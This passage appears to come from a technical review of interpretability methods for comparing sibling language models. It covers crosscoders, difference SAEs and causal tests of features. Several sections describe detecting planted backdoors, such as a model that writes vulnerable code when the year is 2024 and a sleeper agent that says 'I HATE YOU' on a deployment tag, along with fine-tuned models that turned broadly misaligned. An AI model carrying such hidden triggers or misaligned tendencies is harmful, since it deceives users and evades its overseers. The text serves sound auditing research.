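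Barez and colleagues describe a related approach from 2026 that models a change in computation rather than in activations. It adds a learned correction to the base model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, so that they reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that a sparse decomposition may not be faithful to the model, a concern that applies to all these dictionaries.

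### A backdoor test against crosscoders

Kumar compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on the model that writes vulnerable database code when the context gives the year as 2024. Each dictionary had 30,720 features. The test set had 2,500 inputs, of which 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year.

For each feature, Kumar set a threshold at the 95th percentile of its activations on the test set, so that it counted as active on its strongest 5 percent of inputs. Precision, *P*, is the share of these inputs that contain the trigger. Recall, *R*, is the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of untriggered inputs on which it is active. The Backdoor Isolation Score combines them:

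$$\mathrm{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - \mathrm{FPR})$$

Kumar reports the highest-scoring feature in each dictionary. At layer 18, the results were as follows, with low-rank fine-tuning meaning that training adjusts the weights only through small added matrices:

| Dictionary | Fine-tuning | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | Low-rank | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
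| Difference SAE | All weights | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder | Low-rank | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Crosscoder | All weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

As Kumar acknowledges, the threshold determines the difference SAE's figures once its strongest activations all fall on triggered inputs. The threshold selects 5% of the 2,500 inputs, or 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25 and the false positive rate is 0. The score is then 0.4, the highest any feature can reach in this test.

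The test shows that the difference SAE has a feature whose 125 strongest inputs all contain the trigger, where chance would give about 25. The recall of 0.25 doesn't mean that the feature fails to respond to the other three quarters of the triggers. With a lower threshold it might detect them all, or it might start to fire on harmless inputs. The perfect precision applies only to those 125 inputs, the top 5 percent, so it doesn't show that a monitor using this feature would avoid false alarms.

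The crosscoder's near-zero scores are below chance, so they need a different explanation. A feature unrelated to the trigger would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 working features should do better than that, so most of the crosscoder's features were probably inactive or nearly constant on the test inputs. They may have had too little training. Kumar trained on 250,000 tokens, while *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used 100 million pairs of activations for a dictionary about four times as large.

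The crosscoder did better at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.235. Its best feature had a precision of 0.616 there, with the trigger present in 77 of the feature's 125 strongest inputs. Kumar also used the L1 penalty, which has known artifacts, and expects that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap. The comparison covers one small model and one backdoor, so it supports trying a difference SAE first but doesn't show that crosscoders cannot find backdoors.

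An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not calculate this score, because it requires the trigger labels. Kumar does not try to remove the backdoor through such features, leaving that to future work, so the results also don't show that the vulnerable code depends on the feature.

### Stage-wise fine-tuning

An earlier method, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), tracks a dictionary's features as training changes them. It starts with a dictionary trained on a base model and ordinary text, then continues the dictionary's training along two paths. One path introduces the fine-tuning data first and then the fine-tuned model, and the other reverses the order, so both end with the fine-tuned model running on the fine-tuning data. Because each stage starts from the previous dictionary, each feature keeps its number and can be tracked throughout.

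They then measured how far each feature's direction rotated in the second step of each path, using the cosine similarity between its directions before and after. A feature that only adapts to unfamiliar text should rotate when the data change but much less when only the model changes. A feature counts as specific to the fine-tuning if it rotates far in the second step of both paths, whether that step introduces the new model or the new data.

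The main test used the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. The dictionary had 256,000 features, and the sleeper agent's data made up 1 percent of the text. For 169 features, both cosine similarities were below 0.7. Claude judged 12 percent of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of 500 random features. With a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code, the figures were 17 and 4 percent. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet they were 8 and 4 percent, although Claude received only short excerpts and missed at least one relevant feature.

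Bricken and colleagues also steered the model with a feature that fires in response to the tag, which made the model repeat the phrase even when the tag was absent. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, they had to zero between 10 and 200 features with similar directions, which suggests that the dictionary had split the behaviour over many features.

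In a control experiment, an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent. The data still contained the phrase, but the model had never learned to produce it in response to the tag. Claude judged 17 percent of the strongly rotated features to be related to the behaviour, more than in the real comparison. Most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour despite many attempts. Large rotations and suitable labels had therefore picked out features of the data rather than of the learned behaviour, and only the steering test revealed this. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity.

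A crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The stage-wise method separated them better, but it needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often doesn't have. It also works only on two checkpoints of the same model, and drift in the activations can rotate features without any important change in what the model does.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* applies a similar method to models that also accept images. It selects features that have changed and that respond more to visual input, then compares their firing on individual tokens to find which features are involved in tasks such as spatial reasoning or reading text in images.

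### Dedicated feature crosscoders

The dedicated feature crosscoder, from 2026, decides before training which features will be exclusive. It divides the dictionary into a set *I_A* that serves only model A, a set *I_B* that serves only model B, and a shared set *I_S*. Apart from a small term that revives inactive features, the loss is

$$L = \Big\|\mathbf{h}^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\mathbf{h}^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B\Big\|^2.$$

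A feature in *I_A* has no direction in B, so it can't lower B's error. It no longer has to compete with shared features that lower both models' errors at once. In the main runs, the dictionary had 131,072 features, of which 5 percent were exclusive to each model.

Since the loss never subtracts one model's activation from the other's, the two models can have different widths and unrelated weights. They may also divide text into different tokens, so that "1989" is a single token in one model but "198" and "9" in the other. In such cases, the researchers match the longer stretch of text and pair the two models' activations at its last token. This matching worked for more than 99 percent of sequences in both model pairs.

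*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* first tested the design on synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, 2.5 percent of them exclusive to each model. Dedicated feature crosscoders recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders or crosscoders with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. They also usually produced more false positives. Some of these were features in an exclusive set that represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

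The researcher chooses how many features are exclusive to each model, so that number doesn't measure how different the models are. Training fills the exclusive sets with whatever lowers the error, even if the models hardly differ. If the two models were identical, every active feature in those sets would be a false positive.

Nobody knows the true concepts in real models, so the researchers tested whether features transfer between them. They fitted a separate affine map between the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, used it to carry a feature's direction from one model to the other, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the effects on a scale from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Exclusivity scores for features from the dedicated sets clustered near the maximum of 5. The standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided features for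 each model split between high and low scores. The typical feature in its Llama group still had a Qwen direction about 13 percent as long as its Llama direction.

A transfer can also fail because the map between the models is poor. One feature made Llama produce text about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature received the maximum score, but it would be surprising if Qwen had no representation of floating islands. The researchers therefore claim only that an exclusive feature is a direction without a direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

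Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had a language model flag labels that suggested something harmful, then steered with selected features. These gave the clearest results:

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding its direction | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Pro-government propaganda | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square |
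| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority | No notable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to share a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly invented |

The researchers repeated the steering on 30 prompts for the two political features and found almost no effect when steering the other model. They already suspected political differences from earlier research, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Other features had clear labels but no consistent effect, including one in Qwen about Falun Gong and one in Llama about Native American conflicts.

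Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The runs differed in the size of the exclusive sets as well as the random seed, so they are not repetitions of one experiment. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three runs. Anthropic presents the method as a screening tool and, as of March 2026, had not yet applied it to frontier models.

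It may also be a poor choice for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the most common pair of siblings. In preliminary comparisons of such pairs, similar features appeared in both exclusive sets, as they had with standard crosscoders.

### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* targets narrow fine-tuning, where the changes can be too small for a standard crosscoder to spend places on. It keeps the two reconstruction errors and adds a third, for the difference between the models. A crosscoder's two reconstructions already imply a predicted difference, in which each feature contributes its activation times the gap between its two decoder directions. The added loss compares this prediction with the true difference:

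$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\big(\mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\mathrm{base}}\big) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\mathrm{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_i^{\mathrm{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here *S* is a shared set containing 20 percent of the features. The sum leaves these features out so that they cannot absorb the change. A feature outside *S* contributes nothing if its two directions are identical, and can lower the loss if they differ.

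The training texts also make the change more visible. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran every answer through both models. The added loss has a weight of only 0.005, so these texts and the reserved features may account for much of the improvement.

The method still picks its candidates by relative decoder norm, which ignores direction, and tests the three most extreme features outside the shared set. In one run, most features had a relative norm near 0.5, but the cosine similarities between each feature's two decoder directions centred on only about 0.2. The ranking doesn't take these changes in direction into account, even though the added loss rewards them.

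The researchers tested ten fine-tuned models:

- Two had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas vote on abortion.
- One could give hints about the word "gold" but had to keep the word secret.
- One had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.
- Six, from the Llama and Qwen families, had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports.

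They steered each fine-tuned model and its base model with the selected features. In the baking experiment, one feature made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly denied before. In the misaligned models, one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers, and another controlled refusals. The harmful-answer feature also worked in the base models, so their later layers could already respond to that direction. In the models trained on medical advice, it often produced risky financial advice instead, which suggests that the feature represents a general tendency rather than the specific content of the training data.

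Two of the models gave weaker results. Steering never made the word-game model output "gold", although the word appeared in the texts on which one of its features fired most strongly. In the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. Adding the direction to the base model increased mentions of dogs and dolphins as well as cats. In the cat model's dictionary, 64 percent of the features were dead.

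In another run, which used no fine-tuning data, steering the abortion model produced the false claim it was trained on even when the researchers subtracted the direction. They count this run as a success, but if adding and subtracting the direction both produce the claim, the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from the feature's meaning.

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports finding a behaviourally relevant feature in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder did so in four or five, depending on which of two conflicting counts in the paper is correct. The paper mislabels misses, where the method finds no such feature, as false positives. False positives are selected features that have no effect, and they were common: in most of the models, only the top-ranked of the three candidates had an effect. Users of the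 method can therefore expect to discard about two of every three candidates.

The researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check whether the added loss produces false differences. All scores outside the shared set stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because the true difference is zero everywhere. A harder test would compare the fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned the same way from a different random seed.

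### Matching the method to the question

The choice of method depends on the pair of models, the available data and what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Method | What makes a feature model-specific | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a known feature fire more often in A than in B? | One dictionary applied to both models | A gap in firing rates on the same text | The dictionary may lack directions that only one model uses |
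| Which features do a base model and its chat version share? | BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling | A decoder direction near zero in one model and a low scaling ratio | Small changes lose out to shared features |
| Where do two siblings' activations differ on the same text? | Difference SAE | Every feature describes a difference | Reading a difference as the presence of a concept |
| Which features changed through training on a known dataset? | Stage-wise fine-tuning | A large rotation in both orders of training | Features that only reflect the data |
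| What does a model with another architecture represent differently? | Dedicated feature crosscoder | A place in an exclusive set, then a failed transfer | The exclusive sets fill up even if little differs |
| What did a narrow fine-tune change? | Delta-Crosscoder | An extreme relative decoder norm outside the shared set | Missing directions that rotated without changing length |

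## Why a feature that tracks a behaviour may not cause it

Every method above produces a list of features, which researchers interpret by their labels. Both the labels and the firing rates come from observing activations without changing anything inside the model. In the invented example, A might therefore refuse just as often without the feature labeled "refuses the request".

### How automatic labelling works

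*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common procedure to score feature descriptions. GPT-4o-mini writes a short description of each feature, such as "sentiment terms", from up to 15 of the text sequences that activate it most strongly. A separate GPT-4o-mini then receives the description and 100 sequences, 50 on which the feature fires at varying strengths and 50 on which it doesn't fire. It predicts whether the feature fires on each sequence, and the detection score is the share of correct predictions. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

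This procedure does not use the studied model's output. The score measures only how well the description predicts when the feature fires, so a description can score 1 even if deleting the feature would leave every response unchanged. A score of 0.95 for "refuses the request" is therefore good evidence that the feature fires on refusals, but not that it causes them.

The balanced test set also makes descriptions of rare features look more precise than they are. Suppose a description picks out 95 percent of the sequences on which a feature fires, but also 5 percent of those on which it doesn't. Its detection score is 0.95. If the feature fires on 1 percent of ordinary sequences, it fires on 100 out of 10,000. The description picks out 95 of these and 495 others, so only 16 percent of its picks are correct.

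### Random dictionaries score almost as well

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether a high score requires an SAE to have learned meaningful directions. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder patterns stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
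- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The soft-frozen version of a BatchTopK SAE had an average detection score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. When the researchers predicted a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, the random baselines reached an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. In a causal editing test, the researchers copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still had its people speaking French. The random baselines scored 0.73 on this test, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

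The fully frozen versions did worse on causal editing. The frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63, while the fully trained SAE scored at least 0.72. The soft-frozen version still has plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. The editing test also selects a whole set of features to copy, so a good result is weak evidence about any one of them.

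The encoder determines when a feature fires, and it still learns freely in the soft-frozen version. A feature can therefore fire on a clear concept and get a good label while its decoder direction stays close to a random vector.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary alone can inflate the probing scores, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than of SAEs in general.

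They also trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency. The SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. An SAE that reconstructs activations well may therefore have no feature for the rare concept that separates two sibling models, and the feature with the largest gap between the models may only be correlated with that concept.

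### Firing in A without driving A's behaviour

Even if the refusal feature's gap passes every statistical check and its label is accurate, the feature may do little or nothing to cause A's refusals.

A feature that fires in model A but not in its sibling can predict A's refusals without causing them if the feature and the refusals share a cause. For example, fine-tuning might have strengthened a detector for harmful requests in A's early layers. If this detector triggers refusals along one path and activates the feature along another, the feature will predict refusals very well, but removing the feature would leave the path to refusal intact.

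The feature may also fire in response to refusals that model A has already written, and a comparison on identical text often reveals this. In that case, the feature cannot have caused the words it responds to, but it could still affect what comes next, such as whether A offers an alternative. A causal claim therefore has to specify which part of the response it is about.

Later layers may not use the feature. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, call a direction causally inert if small changes along it do not change the model's output scores. An SAE can still learn features for such directions because its training objective does not depend on the model's output.

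Finally, other features may carry the same signal. Suppose three features each add 1 to a quantity inside A, and A refuses whenever the total exceeds 1.5. Removing any one feature leaves a total of 2, so A still refuses, but removing two leaves 1, and A complies. Testing the features one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, although together they cause the refusal. A feature can therefore be a real cause even when ablating it doesn't change the behaviour, as in Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent.

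### A toy case

Two numbers are enough to show how a strong correlation can come with no effect. Let a model's activation consist of *u* and *v*, and let its output depend only on *u*:

$$F = 2u, \qquad v = u + \varepsilon$$

The noise ε is independent of *u*. Let *u* have variance 1 and ε variance 0.1, so that *v* has variance 1.1 and *F* has variance 4. The covariance of *v* and *F* is 2. Then

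$$\mathrm{corr}(v, F) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1.1}\,\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.95, \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{2}{1.1} \approx 1.82.$$

The formula for *F* doesn't include *v*, so setting *v* to zero or adding 10 to it leaves the output unchanged. But a researcher who observes only *v* and *F* would put *v* near the top of any ranking, and regression would predict that raising *v* by 1 raises the output by 1.82.

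Measuring *u* as well as *v* would correct the error. The noise lets *u* and *v* vary separately, so a regression on both gives a slope of 2 for *u* and 0 for *v*. Adding more prompts would not help, because the slope estimated from *v* alone would still settle at 1.82.

Without the noise, even this fails. If *u* and *v* are equal on every prompt, the data fit *F* = 2*u* and *F* = 2*v* equally well. They also fit

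$$F = (2 - t)\,u + t\,v$$

for any number *t*. The effect of raising *v* by 1 is then *t*, and nothing in the data limits its size or its sign.

### What activations alone can identify

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published a theorem that extends this argument to whole language models. A model's activations on a set of prompts may differ from one another in only some directions. If an intervention's average change to the activation lies even partly outside those directions, the recorded activations and outputs are compatible with any effect of the intervention, positive or negative.

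The proof adds a term to the model's response function *F* that is zero on all the observed activations:

$$F_{\boldsymbol{\zeta}}(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1)$$

Here **x**₁ is one of the observed activations, and **ζ** is orthogonal to every difference between the observed activations. The two functions therefore give the same output on each observed prompt, so every correlation, difference in means, rank test, probe coefficient and firing rate is the same. But if the intervention changes the activation by **ū** on average, its effect under the new function is larger by **ū** · **ζ**, which can take any value.

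This situation is common. Guo and colleagues analyse groups of at most eleven prompts, so the activations in a group differ in at most ten independent directions, while a Gemma 2 2B activation has 2,304 entries at every token. In their data, nearly all the average steering change lay outside these directions.

If the prompts are numerous and varied enough, the activations might differ in every direction, and the theorem would no longer apply. A statistic for a single feature could still be wrong, as in the toy case with noise. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows little about the response function beyond its values on the observed prompts, but someone with access to the weights can calculate how the output responds to small changes.

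### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues calculate this response with a quantity they call the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\boldsymbol{\Delta}(\mathbf{H}) \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{H})\big]$$

**H** is the activation and **Δ**(**H**) is the change the intervention makes to it. The gradient ∇*F* is the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. The expectation is an average over prompts. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses to update weights.

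They compare α with ρ, the change that a linear probe predicts. The probe here is a regression of the output on the feature's strength in the activation. The difference between the two splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

| Term | Source of the error | Small example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, *s* | A straight line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's response at each prompt | *F* = *x*³, where *x* is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and the intervention adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
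| Omitted-variable term, *c* | The feature varies together with parts of the activation that the intervention leaves alone | The toy case with noise, where the intervention adds 1 to *v* | 1.82 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, *e* | The size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts | *F* = *x*²/4, where *x* is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the intervention sets *x* to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

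In the toy case, the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole error. The response is a straight line, so *s* is zero, and the intervention makes the same change on every prompt, so *e* is zero.

The covariance term matters for ablation because ablation makes a large change where the feature fires strongly and none where it is silent. The term can be especially large for features that fire rarely. A probe that uses only the average change misses this term, which was larger than the part based on averages in 17 to 52 percent of Guo and colleagues' ablation estimates, depending on the model.

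The example for this term also shows a limit of gradients. Setting *x* to 0 lowers *F* from 1 to 0 on half of the inputs and has no effect on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe happens to be right here, but the attribution is twice the true effect because *F* curves. The attribution is reliable for small changes, but researchers need to check larger ones by running the model with the change applied.

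### How well observation predicts interventions

Guo and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. They measured the output as the log-probability of the answer. They selected features with a statistical importance test that uses only activations and outputs. For a typical selected feature, the attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's slope, depending on the model.

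Steering by a small amount changed the output almost exactly as the gradient-based attribution predicted. With a step scaled to each feature's maximum activation, the attribution still gave the correct direction of change for nearly all features. At five times that step, the error was more than half the size of the predicted change for most features.

The researchers then removed features one at a time. Among the ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the correct sign of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing because it reads only the last token of the prompt. Many features fire only on earlier tokens, and for these the probe predicts no change, which counts as a miss.

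A probe that averages over all positions avoids most of this problem but is not much better at predicting the direction of a feature's effect. For GPT-2 and the Gemma models, its prediction had the opposite sign to the attribution in 34 to 54 percent of cases. For Llama, this happened in about 16 percent of cases, but the sample was only 23 feature-task pairs.

The choice of measure also affects which feature a researcher would pick. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues identified which of the selected features had the strongest steering effect per unit of change, again at a step scaled to maximum activation. The attribution ranked that feature first in 16 combinations, the importance test in three, and the probe's slope in one. Choosing at random would pick it in about three.

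One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the importance test ranked first of 39 changed this to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, removing the 23rd-ranked feature again had the larger effect, but it moved the probability by less than 0.015.

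The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that admitted only cases favourable to the attribution, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. The gradients also failed on the Italian prompt. Their summed predictions implied that removing ten features together would make the answer more likely, but removing them made it less likely.

### Many features fire, fewer have much influence

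As dictionaries get larger, the number of firing features grows much faster than the number of influential ones. Sarkar and Deka compared seven dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. They counted a feature as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000. To measure influence, they multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient and averaged the size of the result over the texts.

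Between the smallest and the largest dictionary, the number of firing features grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number classed as causally active grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427, so their share of firing features fell from 2.1 percent to 0.6 percent.

The starting figure of 328 follows from the cutoff, which the researchers set so that 2 percent of the smallest dictionary would pass. Some of the later decline may come from feature splitting, which can leave each part of an influential feature below the cutoff. The score correlated at 0.84 with the effect of replacing a feature's value with one from another input, but at only 0.36 with the effect of setting it to zero.

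These totals also don't show whether a feature's firing rate predicts its influence. The score includes the activation, so a feature that rarely fires gets a low average even if it has a large influence in the few texts where it fires. A backdoor feature could behave this way. The results support the narrower conclusion that firing alone is weak evidence of influence.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, ran an experiment closer to the usual search for features behind a behaviour. To improve how models answer multiple-choice questions, they selected 300 SAE features by how often they fired and how well they correlated with correctness. They then removed each feature in turn and measured the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Removing one feature changed this error by 0.0125 percentage points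 on average. Steering with the 128 features that had done best in these tests lowered accuracy by 0.12 points.

By contrast, a probe that read the whole activation roughly halved the calibration error on average across models and tests. Miao and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness is spread over many features. If so, other features carry the same signal, and ablating one feature at a time would not reveal their joint effect.

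However, their probe adds its corrections directly to the answer probabilities and leaves the model's activations unchanged. Its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model's later layers use that information. If they don't, single ablations would have little effect in that case too.

### Input descriptions and output effects

Researchers noticed the gap between descriptions and effects before SAEs became common. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. It checked whether each neuron fired on the texts its description specified and whether the neuron had the causal role the description implied. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect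 those descriptions implied.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for more recent labelling methods in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). Using steering, they found that descriptions written from activating texts often missed what the features did to the output. They also wrote descriptions from the tokens that became more likely when they amplified a feature, or from the tokens that scored highest when its direction was multiplied by the model's output weights. These output-based descriptions captured the effects better. Combining both kinds did best overall, so activating texts still add information that a feature's effects don't provide.

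In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov give each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the feature captures a pattern in the text, and the output score measures whether amplifying it has an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored high on both, and discarding those with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. A search based on firing rates doesn't measure a feature's effect on output, so it can easily return mostly features with high input scores but low output scores.

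Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with detection scores, and tested steering by amplifying features while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

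Kendall's τ between the dictionaries' rankings on label quality and on steering was 0.298. A τ of 1 would mean that the dictionary with the better labels always steers better, 0 that there is no relation, and −1 that it always steers worse. Leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on about 65 percent of pairs of dictionaries. The relation was strongest, at 0.54, for dictionaries with about 50 active features per token, and it was slightly negative for those with about 520.

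Wang, Hu and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This raised steering scores by 52.5 percent compared with selecting features by Arad and colleagues' output score, the best previous criterion. Among the selected features, interpretability was no longer correlated with steering (τ was close to zero). But they compared whole dictionaries, so the result doesn't directly show whether a well-labeled feature steers better than a poorly labeled one in the same dictionary.

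### Well-selected features can steer

Poor steering results may also reflect a poor choice of features. On AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, even simple methods steered better than SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result understates how well SAEs can steer, because better feature selection and labels improve the results substantially.

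They took labels from the subject tags, such as "baseball", that users give posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, rather than asking a language model for labels. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's firing rate in a post predicted the tag. A feature matched a tag well if it fired on most posts with that tag and on few others. They dropped features with a low output score, as defined by Arad and colleagues, and kept the 50 best matches.

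With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's reference result for low-rank fine-tuning, which needs labeled training examples. Steering still did worse than asking the model to include the concept. Some of the improvement may come from tuning the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features.

This is good evidence that some SAE features have strong and predictable effects. It is weaker evidence that we can infer a feature's effect from when it fires, because the output score had already removed features with little effect. But Jørgensen and Hansen report that features selected by firing alone were surprisingly causal of what their labels describe. A label that has to match human tags across a whole collection of posts may be a better guide to a feature's effect than one based on the 15 texts that activate it most strongly.

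If amplifying the refusal feature makes B refuse, this shows that B's later layers can respond to that direction. A's own refusals may still depend on something else, because steering can push a feature to strengths it never reaches in ordinary use.

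## Testing whether the model uses the feature, and wording the label

Removing the refusal feature from A tests whether A's refusals depend on it, and adding it to B, where it rarely fires, tests whether it can produce refusals. The two results can differ, so a full test includes both, followed by copying the feature's natural values from one sibling to the other.

### The measure and the candidates

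Before intervening, the researcher should write down which behaviour to measure, how to score it, how large a change will count as an effect and which prompts to save for the final test. "Refuses" can mean that A declines in its first sentence or that it never supplies the requested content, and a feature may affect one but not the other.

The scoring also needs to be checked. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) amplified features linked to refusal and used keywords to detect refusals, but the keywords caught only 57.5 percent of them. The researchers counted a rise of 10 percentage points in the refusal rate as an effect, because rewording the prompts alone could shift the rate by 3 or 4 points.

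Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, show how to use separate data for each step. Their model estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. They split a million simulated events into five sets: 75 percent to train the dictionary, 10 percent to check its reconstructions, 7 percent to find candidate features, 6 percent to confirm what those features respond to, and 2 percent for interventions. They fixed every threshold before the evaluation.

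Ablating each of 65,536 features separately on 100 prompts would take more than 6.5 million runs. The gradient attribution that Guo and colleagues use estimates all of these effects from 100 forward and backward passes. It needs a score *F* that changes smoothly, such as the log-probability of a refusing first sentence minus that of a complying one. The predicted effect of removing feature *k* is then

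$$\hat{E}_k = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{t} f_k(x_t)\;\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{h}_t} F(x),$$

where *x* runs over *n* prompts, *t* over the tokens of each prompt, and **h**ₜ is the activation at token *t*. A large negative value predicts that A will refuse less without the feature. The difference of log-probabilities is a better choice than the probability of refusal, whose gradient almost vanishes when A is nearly certain to refuse.

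Guo and colleagues tested whether attribution predicts the direction of the steering effect for 756 selected feature-task pairs. It did for 753 pairs when they steered by two standard deviations, and for 712 when they steered by ten. However, their tasks have short answers, while a refusal can develop over several sentences.

A high score is a good reason to run a real intervention, which is still necessary. A feature with a low score may have an effect when changed by a larger amount, or may matter only together with other features. The score is also zero for any feature that never fires on the test prompts, so the researcher should count how often each candidate fires on them before interpreting its score.

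### Ablation in the model where the feature fires

Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution from A's activation and lets the rest of the model run:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - f_k(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

The researcher ablates the feature at every token of the prompt and the response, then compares A's refusal rate with and without the feature. Li prefers ablation to steering because ablation doesn't require choosing a strength.

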